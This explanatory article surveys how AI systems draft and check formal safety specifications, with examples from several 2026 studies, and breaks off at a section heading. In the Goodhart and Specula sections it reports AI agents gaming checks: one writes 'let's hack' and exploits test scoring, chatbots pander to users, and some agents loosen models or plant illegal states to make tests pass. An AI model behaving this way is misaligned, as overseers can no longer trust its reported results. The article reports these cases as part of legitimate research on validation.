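# Using AI to write, critique and test formal safety specifications

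## What is a formal safety specification, and why is a good one hard to write?

A formal specification states required behaviour in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Engineers write formal specifications for microchips, aircraft controllers and security software so that a computer can check a design against them, by proof or by systematic testing. A safety specification is a formal specification of which behaviours or effects of an AI system are acceptable. It is meant to capture an intent, which is what the people concerned want. Writing a good one is hard in large part because intent usually exists only in people's heads or in ordinary prose.

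### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is a position paper that argues for basing the safety of advanced AI on such specifications. It introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give a quantitative safety guarantee. Its seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper argues for a research programme and reports no experiments. Its argument starts from the fact that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A million miles of safe test driving supports the claim of a failure rate below about one per million miles only as long as the roads and the other drivers stay as they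 were during the test.

A world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. Without one, a specification can only relate inputs to outputs, for instance by forbidding certain strings in a chatbot's replies. Most safety concerns are about outcomes, and whether a reply leads to somebody's injury depends on facts outside the reply. The model only has to cover what the specification refers to, but it must also represent uncertainty in its predictions. Nobody can predict human behaviour precisely, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose a model that lists a range of possible behaviours, with a guarantee that must hold for all of them. They also show how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over n steps in the model should meet it in reality with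 probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, that guaranteed probability falls to about 37 per cent over a thousand steps.

The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. In the paper's formal definition, it is a function ψ that takes a policy π (the rule by which the AI system chooses actions from what it has observed) and a world model m, and returns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system can, at least in theory, satisfy the specification completely, after which further optimisation gains nothing. A reward function, the usual way to state a goal in machine learning, can instead be unbounded, in which case there is always more to gain from further optimisation. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should decide how much risk the specification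 should tolerate, ideally through collective deliberation.

The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). At best it produces a proof that the system meets the specification in every case the world model allows. Otherwise it may give an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on the right value as computing time grows. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permissible range. The paper ranks verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10, with ad hoc testing at Level 1 and a proof short enough for a human to read at Level 10, and it reserves strong guarantees for Levels 8 and above. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) judged current methods for obtaining such guarantees neither common nor practical for frontier AI in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors.

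### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification matches the intent. Casper and colleagues phrase these as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?", using "validation" to cover the finished system as well as the specification. Verification compares mathematical objects, so its result can be proved. Validation cannot be proved in the same way, because it involves a comparison with what people want. If the specification is wrong, even a flawless proof shows only that the system reliably follows that wrong specification.

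*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a large collection of security software that AI coding agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. A prover checked the code against its specifications, but an encoder for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, was still defective. The paper traces the defect to a gap between the formal specification and the published standard. Test vectors (sample inputs with known correct outputs), interoperability tests and human review of the specifications caught errors that the proofs did not detect. The engineers concluded that once agents can produce verified code with little effort, the bottleneck moves from writing software to specifying it correctly.

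The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what people think it means: the specification, the assumptions (including the world model) and the proof checker. The proof checker is the least worrying of these, because it can be as short as a few hundred lines of code, which experts can check line by line. The specification has no comparable remedy. A second reader helps, but will miss a shared error, which is a mistake that both the reader and the author make.

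### What specifications look like

The smallest useful specifications concern a single function in a program. Suppose a function takes a list of numbers a₁, …, aₙ and returns the largest of them, r:

- Precondition: n ≥ 1.
- Postcondition: r ≥ aᵢ for every i, and r = aⱼ for some j.

The precondition must hold when the function starts, and the postcondition must hold when it finishes. If the precondition requires a non-empty list and somebody passes in an empty one, the function can do anything without violating the specification. Preconditions are therefore assumptions about the function's surroundings, and Dalrymple and colleagues place them in the world model when they sketch a guaranteed translation of programs from C to Rust.

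Even a short postcondition can be wrong. If it left out the clause "r = aⱼ for some j", a program that always returns the largest number the computer can represent would pass. The specification would then be too permissive, meaning that it allows behaviour the intent forbids. If no list could meet the precondition because of a mistake in it, every program would pass. Such a specification is vacuous, meaning that it holds without constraining anything that matters. To find out whether a check can detect mistakes, engineers sometimes run it again on a mutant, a copy of the program or specification with a small deliberate change. For example, the mutant might have a loop that skips the last number in the list.

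An access rule for a computer might state that for every user u and every time t, if u gains access at t, then u has presented valid credentials at t. Dalrymple and colleagues list machines that provably admit nobody without correct credentials among the "low-hanging fruit", the tasks that need no complex specification. But the rule still depends on how "valid" is defined. If the formal definition covers only passwords, while the owner also accepts hardware keys, the rule is too strict because it forbids access that the owner intends to allow.

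Many safety requirements concern the order of events over time. The standard tool for expressing them is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. An LTL formula is a statement about a trace, which is the sequence of states or events in one possible run of a system. LTL adds a few time operators to the ordinary logical symbols. In the table, p and q stand for statements that are true or false at a given step.

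| Symbol | Name | True at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p | not | p is false at that step |
| p ∧ q | and | p and q are both true |
| p → q | implies | q is true, or p is false |
| X p | next | p is true at the next step |
| F p | finally | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | globally | p is true now and at every later step |
| p W q | weak until | p is true at every step before q first becomes true; if q never does, p stays true for ever |

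A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step of the trace.

In an invented example, an AI agent controls a drug pump in a hospital, and the intent is "every dose must be approved". Approvals (approve) and doses (dose) are separate events, so a step in the trace may contain either one or neither, but never both. Here are three candidate specifications for this intent.

Candidate A: (¬dose) W approve

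The part in brackets means "no dose at this step". The operator W applies it to every step until the first approval, so the whole formula means that no dose comes before the first approval. A trace with no approval satisfies the formula if and only if it also has no dose. The stricter operator U, plain "until", would also require an approval to occur eventually, so a pump that stayed idle forever without an approval would violate the specification. Once the first approval has occurred, A places no further restrictions on the trace.

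Candidate B: A ∧ G(dose → X((¬dose) W approve))

B keeps A and adds a clause. G applies that clause at every step, and the arrow restricts it to steps at which a dose occurs. From the next step onwards (X), there must again be no dose until an approval, so each dose needs a fresh approval. Without A, the first dose would need no approval, because the clause takes effect only after a dose. Without X, the clause would require "no dose until an approval" starting at the step at which the dose occurs. Since a dose and an approval cannot share a step, the formula would then forbid every dose.

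Candidate C: G(approve → F dose)

At every step, if an approval occurs, a dose occurs at some later step. F also covers the present step, but the two events occur at separate steps. A single dose after several approvals satisfies the formula for all of them.

A trace that violates A or B does so at a definite moment, when the offending dose is given, but no finite record can show that C has been violated, because the missing dose may still come. Specialists in formal methods, the field of computer science that deals with specification and proof, call A and B safety properties and C a liveness property. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, so C could be a safety specification in their sense.

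Given a finite model of the pump's controller, software can automatically check the controller against any of the three candidate formulas. It builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that violate the formula, then searches for a run of the controller that the automaton accepts. Any such run is a counterexample, and if none exists, the controller meets the specification. This check doesn't show the engineers whether the candidate they chose is a good one. To judge that, they need distinguishing cases, which are concrete cases that one candidate accepts and another rejects.

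### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a safety specification by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: there is no safety specification.
- Level 1: a pool of human judges assesses the system's safety by intuition and preference.
- Level 2: the specification is in natural language, and a black-box AI system interprets it.
- Level 3: people write formal specifications by hand, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise.
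- Level 4: the specification is in logic at the top, but neural networks that nobody has interpreted tie some of its human concepts to physical states.
- Level 5: AI systems synthesise the parts of the specification, and people audit every part.
- Level 6: people write formal specifications by hand for comprehensive safety properties, with substantial effort.
- Level 7: the specification encodes everything that humans might want, in all contexts.

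The pump formulas belong at Level 3. AI developers also publish documents called a model "specification" or "constitution", which Casper and colleagues call an emerging best practice. These documents are prose for an AI system to interpret, so they are closest to Level 2 and are not formal specifications in the sense used here.

Level 5 is the first at which AI helps write the specification. It ranks above Level 4 because a person can read every part, and it avoids most of the hand-writing that makes Level 6 so expensive. People mostly audit formulas instead of writing them, and they have to check how the parts fit together as well as each part alone. In the pump example, an auditor who read only the second clause of B would find it a sensible rule about fresh approvals. The auditor would see that the clause leaves the first dose unguarded only by reading it alongside A, or by noticing that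 A is missing.

### Where the difficulty lies

Writing specifications is routine in some fields. Control engineers specify that a robot avoids collisions or that a drone stays within a safe region, and others write specifications for the software in medical devices. Specifications become harder to write as the setting becomes more open. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. The specification could define harm by the advice's effects, but then the world model must cover all the facts on which those effects depend. It could instead forbid advice that the chatbot itself "believes" to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a black-box model. Under either definition, "harm" is vague, and competent speakers disagree about borderline cases, although there are attempts to define it mathematically.

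It sometimes helps to specify the whole system instead of its components. Nobody can write down what it takes for a neural network to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image, but people can write a rule that the car must keep a certain distance from pedestrians. This approach works better for cars than for chatbots because the harm in question is physical and easy to locate.

Another way out is to specify a proxy, something easier to define and measure that usually tracks what people care about. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, an idea the economist Charles Goodhart introduced in 1975: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose the makers of the pump use the number of times a patient presses the call button as a proxy for pain. On an ordinary ward the two rise and fall together. But a system that searches for ways to reduce the number of presses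 may settle on heavy sedation, because heavily sedated patients don't press the button. The correlation held in the situations people had produced so far, but optimisation moved the ward into a new one. A specification that is good enough for a weak system may therefore be inadequate for a strong one, which searches more widely.

There is evidence of this in real systems. Casper and colleagues point to chatbots that learned to pander to users' opinions after training that rewarded answers users approved of. They also cite an AI system that wrote "let's hack", then exploited flaws in the scoring of its programming work to pass the tests without solving the problems. One defence is to write a conservative specification, using a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as a requirement that the system have no incentive to influence the outside world. However, such a strict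 condition also rules out a good deal of useful behaviour.

If people cannot write the specification, reward learning might learn it from what they do. It assumes that a person's preferences take the form of a reward function and infers that function from data such as the person's choices. For most sources of data, however, many different reward functions fit equally well, and Dalrymple and colleagues stress that the ambiguity remains even with infinite data. Suppose, for example, that a clinician has approved doses only in the daytime. She may object to doses at night, or there may have been no patients at night. More daytime records cannot show which explanation is true, but a pump's correct behavior at night depends on it. The inference is also very sensitive to assumptions about how choices reflect preferences, and people typically cannot read and audit the learned function.

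All this assumes a single intent, but people disagree about how AI systems should behave. Casper and colleagues think this problem can't be fully solved, only managed through accepted procedures such as voting.

Even when one person writes the specification and the intent is plain, translating it into formal language causes mistakes. In the experiments of *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), people translated English sentences into LTL, which the paper describes as "fraught with errors". One misconception was about the two kinds of "until", and even someone who gave a correct answer could hold it. The paper's example is the formula "x until y, and finally y". The second half is redundant because plain "until" already requires y to happen, so somebody who adds it may well be thinking of the weak "until", which does not. A writer with the same belief who left out "finally y" on purpose would get a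 stricter formula than intended. Spot-checks found some evidence of misconceptions behind correct answers, though the researchers did not study them systematically. Participants in one round were used to tools that check what a formula means but had been told to check only its form, so working engineers may do somewhat better. Machines have a similar weakness. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on formal verification for AI agents, found that automatic translation from natural language usually produces well-formed formulas but much less often produces formulas with the right meaning, so a proof built on them risks false assurance.

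Dalrymple and colleagues call the challenges serious, but reply that they are not unique to their approach, since most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what a system should do or optimise for. They also argued in 2024 that further progress in AI "will tend to make it easier to create good safety specifications". They wrote that AI systems could suggest new specifications, critique proposed ones, and generate examples of cases on which two candidate specifications differ. They make this argument in three sentences at the end of their discussion of specifications and cite no experiment for it.

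## How do AI systems draft formal specifications, and how good are the drafts?

A language model can turn a sentence of English into a formula in seconds. Most of the work in current drafting systems is finding the requirements in a long document and setting aside those that the formal language cannot express beforehand, then using software tools to catch mistakes afterwards. Before these systems, Cosler and colleagues (2023) released nl2spec, an interactive tool that used language models to translate English into temporal logic, and Endres and colleagues (2024) had models turn descriptions of functions into postconditions.

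### From prose to formulas

Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues built a pipeline that drafts formal specifications for robots that work alongside people (*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, 2026). It takes a prose description of a scenario, such as a robot delivering coffee. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview carries out each stage, with different instructions for each.

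In the pipeline's first stage, extraction, the model reads the description and lists the requirements in sentences such as "The robot shall...". To score this stage, the researchers wrote their own lists for three scenarios, with a total of 71 requirements. The model produced 55, of which 24 matched a requirement on the researchers' lists, 21 partly matched one and 10 matched none. It missed 28 of the 71. Many of the omissions matter for safety, including conditions that prevent endless loops and ways to detect a failure. In a scenario about transporting objects, the model left out both the robot's battery charge and the person's fatigue. It also added requirements that weren't in the text, such as a safe following distance. That rule may be sensible, but somebody has to decide whether it belongs in the specification.

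The language model next filters out requirements that cannot be checked against the formal model of the scenario, which serves as the world model. The formal model leaves many things out. For instance, it cannot represent physical damage, so requirements about damage cannot be checked. The researchers judged 52 of their 71 requirements checkable. The language model kept 49 of those 52 and correctly dropped 14 of the other 19. Filtering spares the translator requirements that the formal model cannot express, but the dropped requirements may be as important as the rest. A proof about the remaining requirements does not cover them, and unless somebody keeps a list of what was removed, readers may think the final specification is more complete than it is.

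The model then translates what is left into queries for UPPAAL, a tool for checking models of real-time systems. A basic query has the form P[<=τ](<> p) and returns the probability that p becomes true within τ time units. The symbol <> is the "finally" operator of LTL, here with a deadline. For a requirement that the robot reach the coffee machine within two minutes, τ could be 120 seconds, and p could be the condition that the robot's coordinates match the machine's. The instructions include the grammar of the query language and rules that connect words in the description to variables in the formal model. Some requirements need more than one query, so the 52 requirements produced 72 queries.

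Finally, the pipeline checks the queries. UPPAAL's compiler accepted 69 of the 72, or 95.8 per cent. Only 25 were identical to the researchers' own, but a language model acting as judge accepted another 31 as equivalent, bringing the total to 56, or 77.8 per cent. A judge is needed because the same requirement can be written in many ways. For example, a query can define the robot's arrival by its coordinates or by the completion of its "navigate" action. The judge's acceptance rate varied widely, from all 25 of the differently worded queries in a factory scenario to only 3 of 12 in the transport scenario. The judge also appears to have been the same Gemini model that wrote the queries, so it could have made the same errors in both roles.

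Tagliaferro and colleagues tested each stage separately with correct input, so errors did not carry over from one stage to the next, as they would in use. Multiplying the shares of requirements found (61 per cent, counting partial matches), kept (94 per cent) and translated correctly (78 per cent) gives a success rate of about 44 per cent for the whole process. This is only a rough estimate, because the last figure counts queries and the others count requirements.

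### Repair from tool feedback

Tagliaferro and colleagues left repair to future work. In other systems, when a tool rejects a draft, the model receives the error message and tries again. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) describes a system that does this while the draft is still incomplete.

One example is a programming puzzle. A field of n × m cells contains some walls, and a bomb destroys every wall in its row and column. The program must report whether one bomb can clear the field and, if so, where to put it. Expecto has a language model write the top-level formula first. This formula uses two conditions, ValidPos (the bomb is inside the field) and WipesAll (the bomb destroys every wall), which the model has described only in English. Later rounds turn these descriptions into formulas one at a time.

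After each round, Expecto checks the draft's grammar and types, then tests it on any examples the user has supplied. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true. Conditions that have no formula yet can take any value, so if the draft still cannot be true for a correct example, the parts already written must contain a mistake. Suppose the example is a field of one cell with the bomb at position (1, 1), and the model has defined ValidPos by counting from zero, as 0 ≤ x < n. This is false for x = 1 and n = 1, so the draft rejects the example however WipesAll is later defined. Expecto sends the failed example back to the model, which gets up to three attempts at a repair. Expecto also develops several candidates in parallel, so that it can still succeed if one starts badly.

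Lee and Heo scored the drafts with tests. A draft passed if it accepted every correct pair of input and output and rejected more than half of the incorrect pairs, which they made by shuffling outputs among inputs. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, Expecto's drafts passed on 103 of the 164 short Python tasks in a collection called HumanEval+ and on 59 of 127 harder competition problems. When Expecto checked only grammar and types, its drafts passed on 85 and 35. Using a solver to find contradictory or trivial formulas raised this to 93 and 40, and the rest of the gain came from three examples per task. On the harder problems, the examples helped much more than the solver. This makes sense, because the examples supply some information about what the user wants, which the solver's check doesn't use.

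Most of the drafts that failed were too permissive. Expecto starts from a formula that allows everything and adds constraints, so stopping early leaves a draft that allows too much. Overly permissive drafts were far more common on real software. Lee and Heo took 501 Java methods involved in known bugs and gave the model each method's documentation comment and source code. Only 42 drafts accepted the tests that the program should pass and also caught the bug, while 401 accepted those tests but missed it. An earlier tool by Endres and colleagues produced at best 14 drafts that did both.

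A draft specification can catch the bug in a program and still be wrong elsewhere. One draft specified a method that computes binomial coefficients, the number of ways to choose k things from n, and that went wrong on large numbers. The draft correctly defines the coefficient mathematically, but as printed it also seems to forbid any result when n is above 66. According to the method's comment, 66 is the largest n for which every coefficient fits into the computer's integer format. Some coefficients still fit when n is larger. For example, the number of ways to choose one thing from 67 is only 67.

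### The gap between "compiles" and "correct"

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models on the same 164 Python tasks. For each task, the model received a description and a correct solution, then wrote a precondition and postcondition for Rocq, a proof assistant. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written by a person or an AI system.

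The researchers discarded any draft that did not compile. For each remaining draft, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had to prove in Rocq that the draft accepts the correct test cases, which averaged about 756 per task. The researchers used this model for all the drafts because it was the best of the six at such proofs. They then tested each draft against ten incorrect outputs for its task, which came from mutants of the correct solution. A draft failed if the model could prove that the draft accepts any of these outputs.

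| Model that wrote the drafts | Compiled (of 164) | Passed all tests (of 164) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 (78.05%) | 46 (28.05%) |
| GPT-5 | 110 (67.07%) | 25 (15.24%) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 (59.76%) | 24 (14.63%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 (19.51%) | 3 (1.83%) |
| GPT-4o | 24 (14.63%) | 7 (4.27%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 (7.93%) | 2 (1.22%) |

A proof attempt can fail because the specification is wrong or because the prover is not good enough, and the result looks the same in both cases, so the last column does not show the share of correct drafts. Yang and colleagues also ran the test on specifications that experienced researchers had written by hand and reviewed for each other, and only 50 of the 164 passed (30.49 per cent). The experts are unlikely to have got more than two thirds of these simple tasks wrong, so most of those failures were probably due to the prover.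 On this test, the best model came close to the experts' pass rate, though it often passed on different tasks.

Passing the check doesn't guarantee that a draft is correct either. When the model judged that a draft rejected an incorrect output, the researchers accepted that judgement without a proof, because rejection can be harder to prove. Every draft that passed the tests with correct outputs also passed those with incorrect outputs. The drafts may have been precise, or the check may have been too weak to catch imprecise ones.

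Expecto's much higher score on the same tasks, 103 passes, is not comparable with this one. Expecto uses a simpler language and an automatic solver, it repairs its drafts, and its specifications need to reject only a little over half of the incorrect outputs to pass.

Most of the compilation errors were simple. Of the 156 drafts by the three strongest models that failed to compile, 45 per cent confused types, such as two kinds of whole number that Rocq keeps apart, and 22 per cent used a library without importing it. A compiler reports such errors, so a repair loop can remove many of them. Errors of meaning are harder to find. In one task, a function must return the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification that compiled. To express "first", it required every position of the returned string to be no later than every position of a longest string. In the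 list "a", "a", the returned string occurs at positions 0 and 1, so the specification requires, among other things, that 1 ≤ 0. No answer can satisfy this, so the specification is too strict and would reject a correct program.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers gave them short prompts and no chance to repair a specification. A full drafting system with a newer model can do more than these figures show.

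### Starting from intent or from code

The models in that experiment could see a correct solution while they wrote, but code outside a benchmark may have bugs. Drafting from code means working out what a program does and writing that down as what it should do. If the program has a bug, the draft may record the bug as a requirement, and verification will then succeed because the program does exactly what the draft describes. Drafting from intent instead starts from statements of what people want, such as requirements documents, manuals and comments.

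Suppose the hospital drug pump's software asks for approval before only the first dose. A specification drafted from that software could well be candidate A, (¬dose) W approve. The pump would satisfy it, so the proof would not reveal the fault the specification was meant to catch, which is that the pump doesn't ask for approval before later doses.

For this reason, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *KAPILOT*, withhold a function's code from the model that drafts its specification. Their system, KaPilot, drafts specifications for "unsafe" functions in the programming language Rust. In these functions, the programmer takes over some of the compiler's responsibility for memory safety. One AI agent reads the documentation, follows its cross-references and lists the safety requirements and their sources. Another turns the list into preconditions and postconditions. A tool called Kani then checks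 the function against them and sends any counterexample back for repair.

The difference shows in a function that moves a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address. AutoSpec, an earlier tool that works from code, wrote the same precondition in three different ways, each requiring that the distance not be too large for the computer's integer format. The documentation also requires the old and new addresses to lie within the same allocated block of memory, but nothing in the code states this. KaPilot included the requirement. Kani revealed AutoSpec's omission by rejecting its specification. It would not have done so if the code and the specification had agreed.

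Using GPT-5 on 54 functions from Rust's standard library, KaPilot produced 31 specifications at least as good as the experts' own, compared with 17 for AutoSpec. KaPilot also has more elaborate checks and repairs, so the comparison doesn't show how much withholding the code helped. When Wang and colleagues reduced the feedback to Kani's bare error messages and removed the step that picks the best draft, the number of specifications that met the same standard fell from 31 to 12.

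Documentation may be out of date or omit unusual cases, and Wang and colleagues found that poor documentation leads to missing constraints. For many large systems, the code and its history are the fullest record of what the designers wanted.

### Specula: drafting from code, with safeguards

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) start largely from code and try to control the risks of doing so. Their system, *Specula*, is a set of AI agents that write specifications for databases, consensus protocols and other software in which many processes run at once. Bugs in such software may appear only when events happen in a rare order, which ordinary tests seldom produce. Specula writes in TLA+, a specification language for this kind of software. It produces a model of how the software moves between states, and invariants, which are statements that must hold in every state the software can reach. A model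 checker then searches these states for one in which an invariant fails.

The agents have to cite evidence for every invariant. Across 48 systems, they cite code or its comments for 87 per cent of the invariants, issue reports and similar discussions for 74 per cent, and documentation or other literature for 20 per cent, with more than one kind for many invariants. The discussions help the agents tell whether odd behaviour is a bug or a deliberate choice, which code alone cannot settle. MongoDB, a widely used database, copies data between machines by a method based on a standard protocol called Raft. Raft treats an entry as committed only once a majority of machines have saved it to permanent storage. MongoDB can be set to treat an entry as committed once a majority hold it in memory, which is faster but less durable. Specula's agents found the origin of this choice in the revision history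 and wrote a weaker invariant to match. If the change had been a mistake, the agents would have made it a requirement by the same reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues assume that any agent output may be wrong, so they make the agents test their drafts in two ways. The first is trace validation, in which Specula records real runs of the software and checks that the model allows them. An agent can cheat this test by making the model so loose that it allows almost anything. This is a form of reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task. Specula therefore also uses the model checker to test the model against the invariants, which exposes a model that allows too much. For example, while repairing a model of Kudu, a data storage system, an agent let each new message overwrite the end of a machine's log. The model then fitted the recorded runs, but the model checker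 showed that a delayed message could erase a committed entry. The correct repair overwrites entries only where they conflict.

When the model checker finds a violation, an agent must write a test that reproduces it in the real software. The agent's instructions forbid planting an illegal state or calling internal functions directly. How well this safeguard works depends on the model. In a trial on five systems with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached this stage. The agents recognised 33 as false, but for the other 6 they planted illegal states to make the test succeed. Cheng and colleagues saw no such cheating with the stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

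Specula found 249 bugs in the 48 systems, of which 207 were new. The researchers reported 89 to developers, who have so far confirmed 68 and fixed 24. One bug was a deadlock that had been in libgomp, the GCC compiler's library for coordinating parallel threads, for at least five years. Another causes MongoDB to mark the wrong data migration task as ready and delete the wrong data. On the five systems in the trial, Opus 4.8 found 62 bugs with Specula, 3 with standard TLA+ tools and 2 on its own. Most of the gain therefore came from how Specula made the agents work and check, not from the model's ability to write TLA+.

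Checking a system took 1.43 to 9.86 hours (median 3.69) and cost $19 to $168 in model fees (median $57). Members of the same group had previously spent months writing such specifications by hand for ZooKeeper and Asterinas, two other large systems. Specula needs no human help to write the specifications, but people still have to judge the results. The paper reports how long this took in only one case, libgomp, where confirming two bugs took about 1.5 hours after roughly six hours of computing. One case is not enough to estimate the human effort for a typical system.

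The bugs show that many of the invariants were useful, but not how many were missing or too weak. In 36 of the 48 systems, Specula had to revise invariants that its agents had written. One of them, that two gateways in a network are never both on standby, took four counterexamples to correct. Such revisions bring an invariant closer to what the software does, which is an improvement if the software is right. But if an agent mistakes a bug for a design decision, the revision removes the requirement that would have exposed the bug.

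### Drafts without a reference answer

To score a draft, researchers need something to compare it with. Tagliaferro and colleagues used their own lists and queries, Yang and colleagues used tests from correct programs, and Wang and colleagues used specifications written by experts. Cheng and colleagues could compare their models with running code, but they still wrote invariants by hand for five systems to measure the models' quality.

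Comparison is difficult even with a reference specification. For 29 tasks in Yang and colleagues' experiment, both a human specification and a machine draft passed the tests. The prover showed the two to be equivalent in 9 of these tasks. In 3 more, it proved one direction, and the researchers confirmed the equivalence by hand. It proved neither direction in the other 17.

A new safety property usually has no reference. For example, engineers specifying when an AI agent may give a drug have no correct agent from which to generate hundreds of test cases. Yang and colleagues point out that their method needs only a description and some examples of right and wrong behaviour. But somebody must decide which behaviour is right, and for a new property that decision is a large part of writing the specification.

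KaPilot's results suggest that many bad drafts can go unnoticed when there are no expert specifications to compare them with. With GPT-5, Kani verified 48 of the 54 functions that had expert specifications (88.9 per cent), but only 31 of those 48 drafts were good. The other 17 were incomplete or vacuous. Two of the researchers spent more than 30 hours sorting the drafts from three models by comparing them with the experts' versions. Wang and colleagues also ran KaPilot on 70 functions from popular Rust libraries that had no expert specifications. Kani verified 50 of them (71.4 per cent), and the researchers did not try to separate the good drafts from the bad. If the proportion of bad drafts was the same as before, about 18 of those 50 are bad. There may be more, because the documentation for these functions was shorter.

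## How do errors in a specification pass unnoticed?

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. A prover will certify the program, and the proof will be correct. An engineer who notices the problem might also require every number in the input to occur in the output. But a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 still passes, although it has lost a 3. The specification matches the intent only once it requires each number to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input.

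The proof cannot reveal errors in the specification because it does not include what people intended. Let P be the set of behaviours the program can produce (here, pairs of input and output), S the set the specification allows, and I the set people intend to allow. Verification establishes that the specification allows everything the program does, or P ⊆ S. People want P ⊆ I, which follows from the proof if S ⊆ I, but S ⊆ I has to be checked separately through validation.

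Errors that make a specification too strict are easier to notice than errors that make it too permissive. If a specification is too strict, a correct program may fail verification, which gives engineers a reason to recheck the specification. If it is too permissive, the correct program passes along with some incorrect ones, so engineers have no reason to recheck it. This makes it more worrying that most of the failed drafts in Lee and Heo's experiments with Expecto were too permissive.

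### Four kinds of error

Most specification errors fall into four kinds. The table illustrates them with the hospital drug pump, where the intended requirement is that every dose must be approved and safe. In the third row, "record" means an entry in the pump's log.

| Kind of error | Example | Why verification succeeds anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | An engineer writes (¬dose) W approve and believes that it covers every dose. | The controller waits for approval before the first dose, and the formula requires nothing more. |
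| Missing requirement | The specification demands a fresh approval for each dose but sets no limit on its size. | A controller that gives ten times the normal dose after an approval meets the specification. |
| Vacuous statement | To make the pump log approved doses, an engineer writes G((approve ∧ dose) → record). | An approval and a dose never share a step, so the formula is true even if the log stays empty. |
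| False assumption about the surroundings | The world model assumes that each command reaches the pump exactly once. | The controller sends one command per approval, but a faulty network may deliver it twice. |

A careful reader can find a wrong meaning or a vacuous statement by working through the formula. Nothing in the formula shows that a requirement is missing, so the reader has to think of the requirement independently. A false assumption may not be in the specification, because it often belongs to the world model.

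### Bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for specification errors in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems whose developers had published machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers. The researchers read the code and specifications, tested the programs on faulty networks and disks, and spent more than eight months searching for bugs in the protocols the servers use to coordinate.

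The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in or around the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The researchers also sampled 555 bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and do much more. Still, the proofs seem to have worked well for the part they covered.

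One of the two specification bugs was a missing requirement in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and clients usually expect the servers to carry it out only once. IronFleet's program discarded duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single operation on a counter to leave it in any state. The developers already knew the requirement was absent but did not consider this a bug, because they did not think it was part of the consistency guarantee they had set out to prove. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Whether an absent requirement is a bug depends on what the specification was meant to guarantee, and the developers and their reviewers understood that differently.

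The other was a vacuous check in an example program for Chapar. In the program, one user uploads a photo and then publishes a post about it, and anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The check tested whether the post was there instead of the photo, and the program reaches the check only if the post is there, so the check could never fail.

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment the software ran in. Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, but the algorithm assumed a reliable network. A duplicated message could therefore replace a newer value with an older one. Verdi's recovery code assumed that every entry in its log on disk was complete. A crash could leave a half-written entry, and the server would then crash each time it tried to restart. Another Verdi bug appeared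 in code generated from a verified program, because the proof did not cover memory use. If a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the leading server could run out of memory for nested function calls and crash.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers may have missed bugs in parts of the trusted base that they examined less closely. All the bugs they found were at the interfaces between verified code and everything else, in components that typically have only a few hundred lines. Testers can concentrate on those components, and the researchers' testing tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs. However, these systems implement protocols that computer scientists have studied for decades. A specification for a new kind of AI system would have received far less scrutiny, so specification errors could make up a larger share of its bugs.

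Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component can violate a verified property only if the developers make a mistake in the program and a matching one in the specification or the verifier. But this protection depends on the two mistakes being independent. If the same AI model writes both the program and the specification, a single misunderstanding can produce matching mistakes in both, and the proof will still succeed.

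### What people notice when they read a specification

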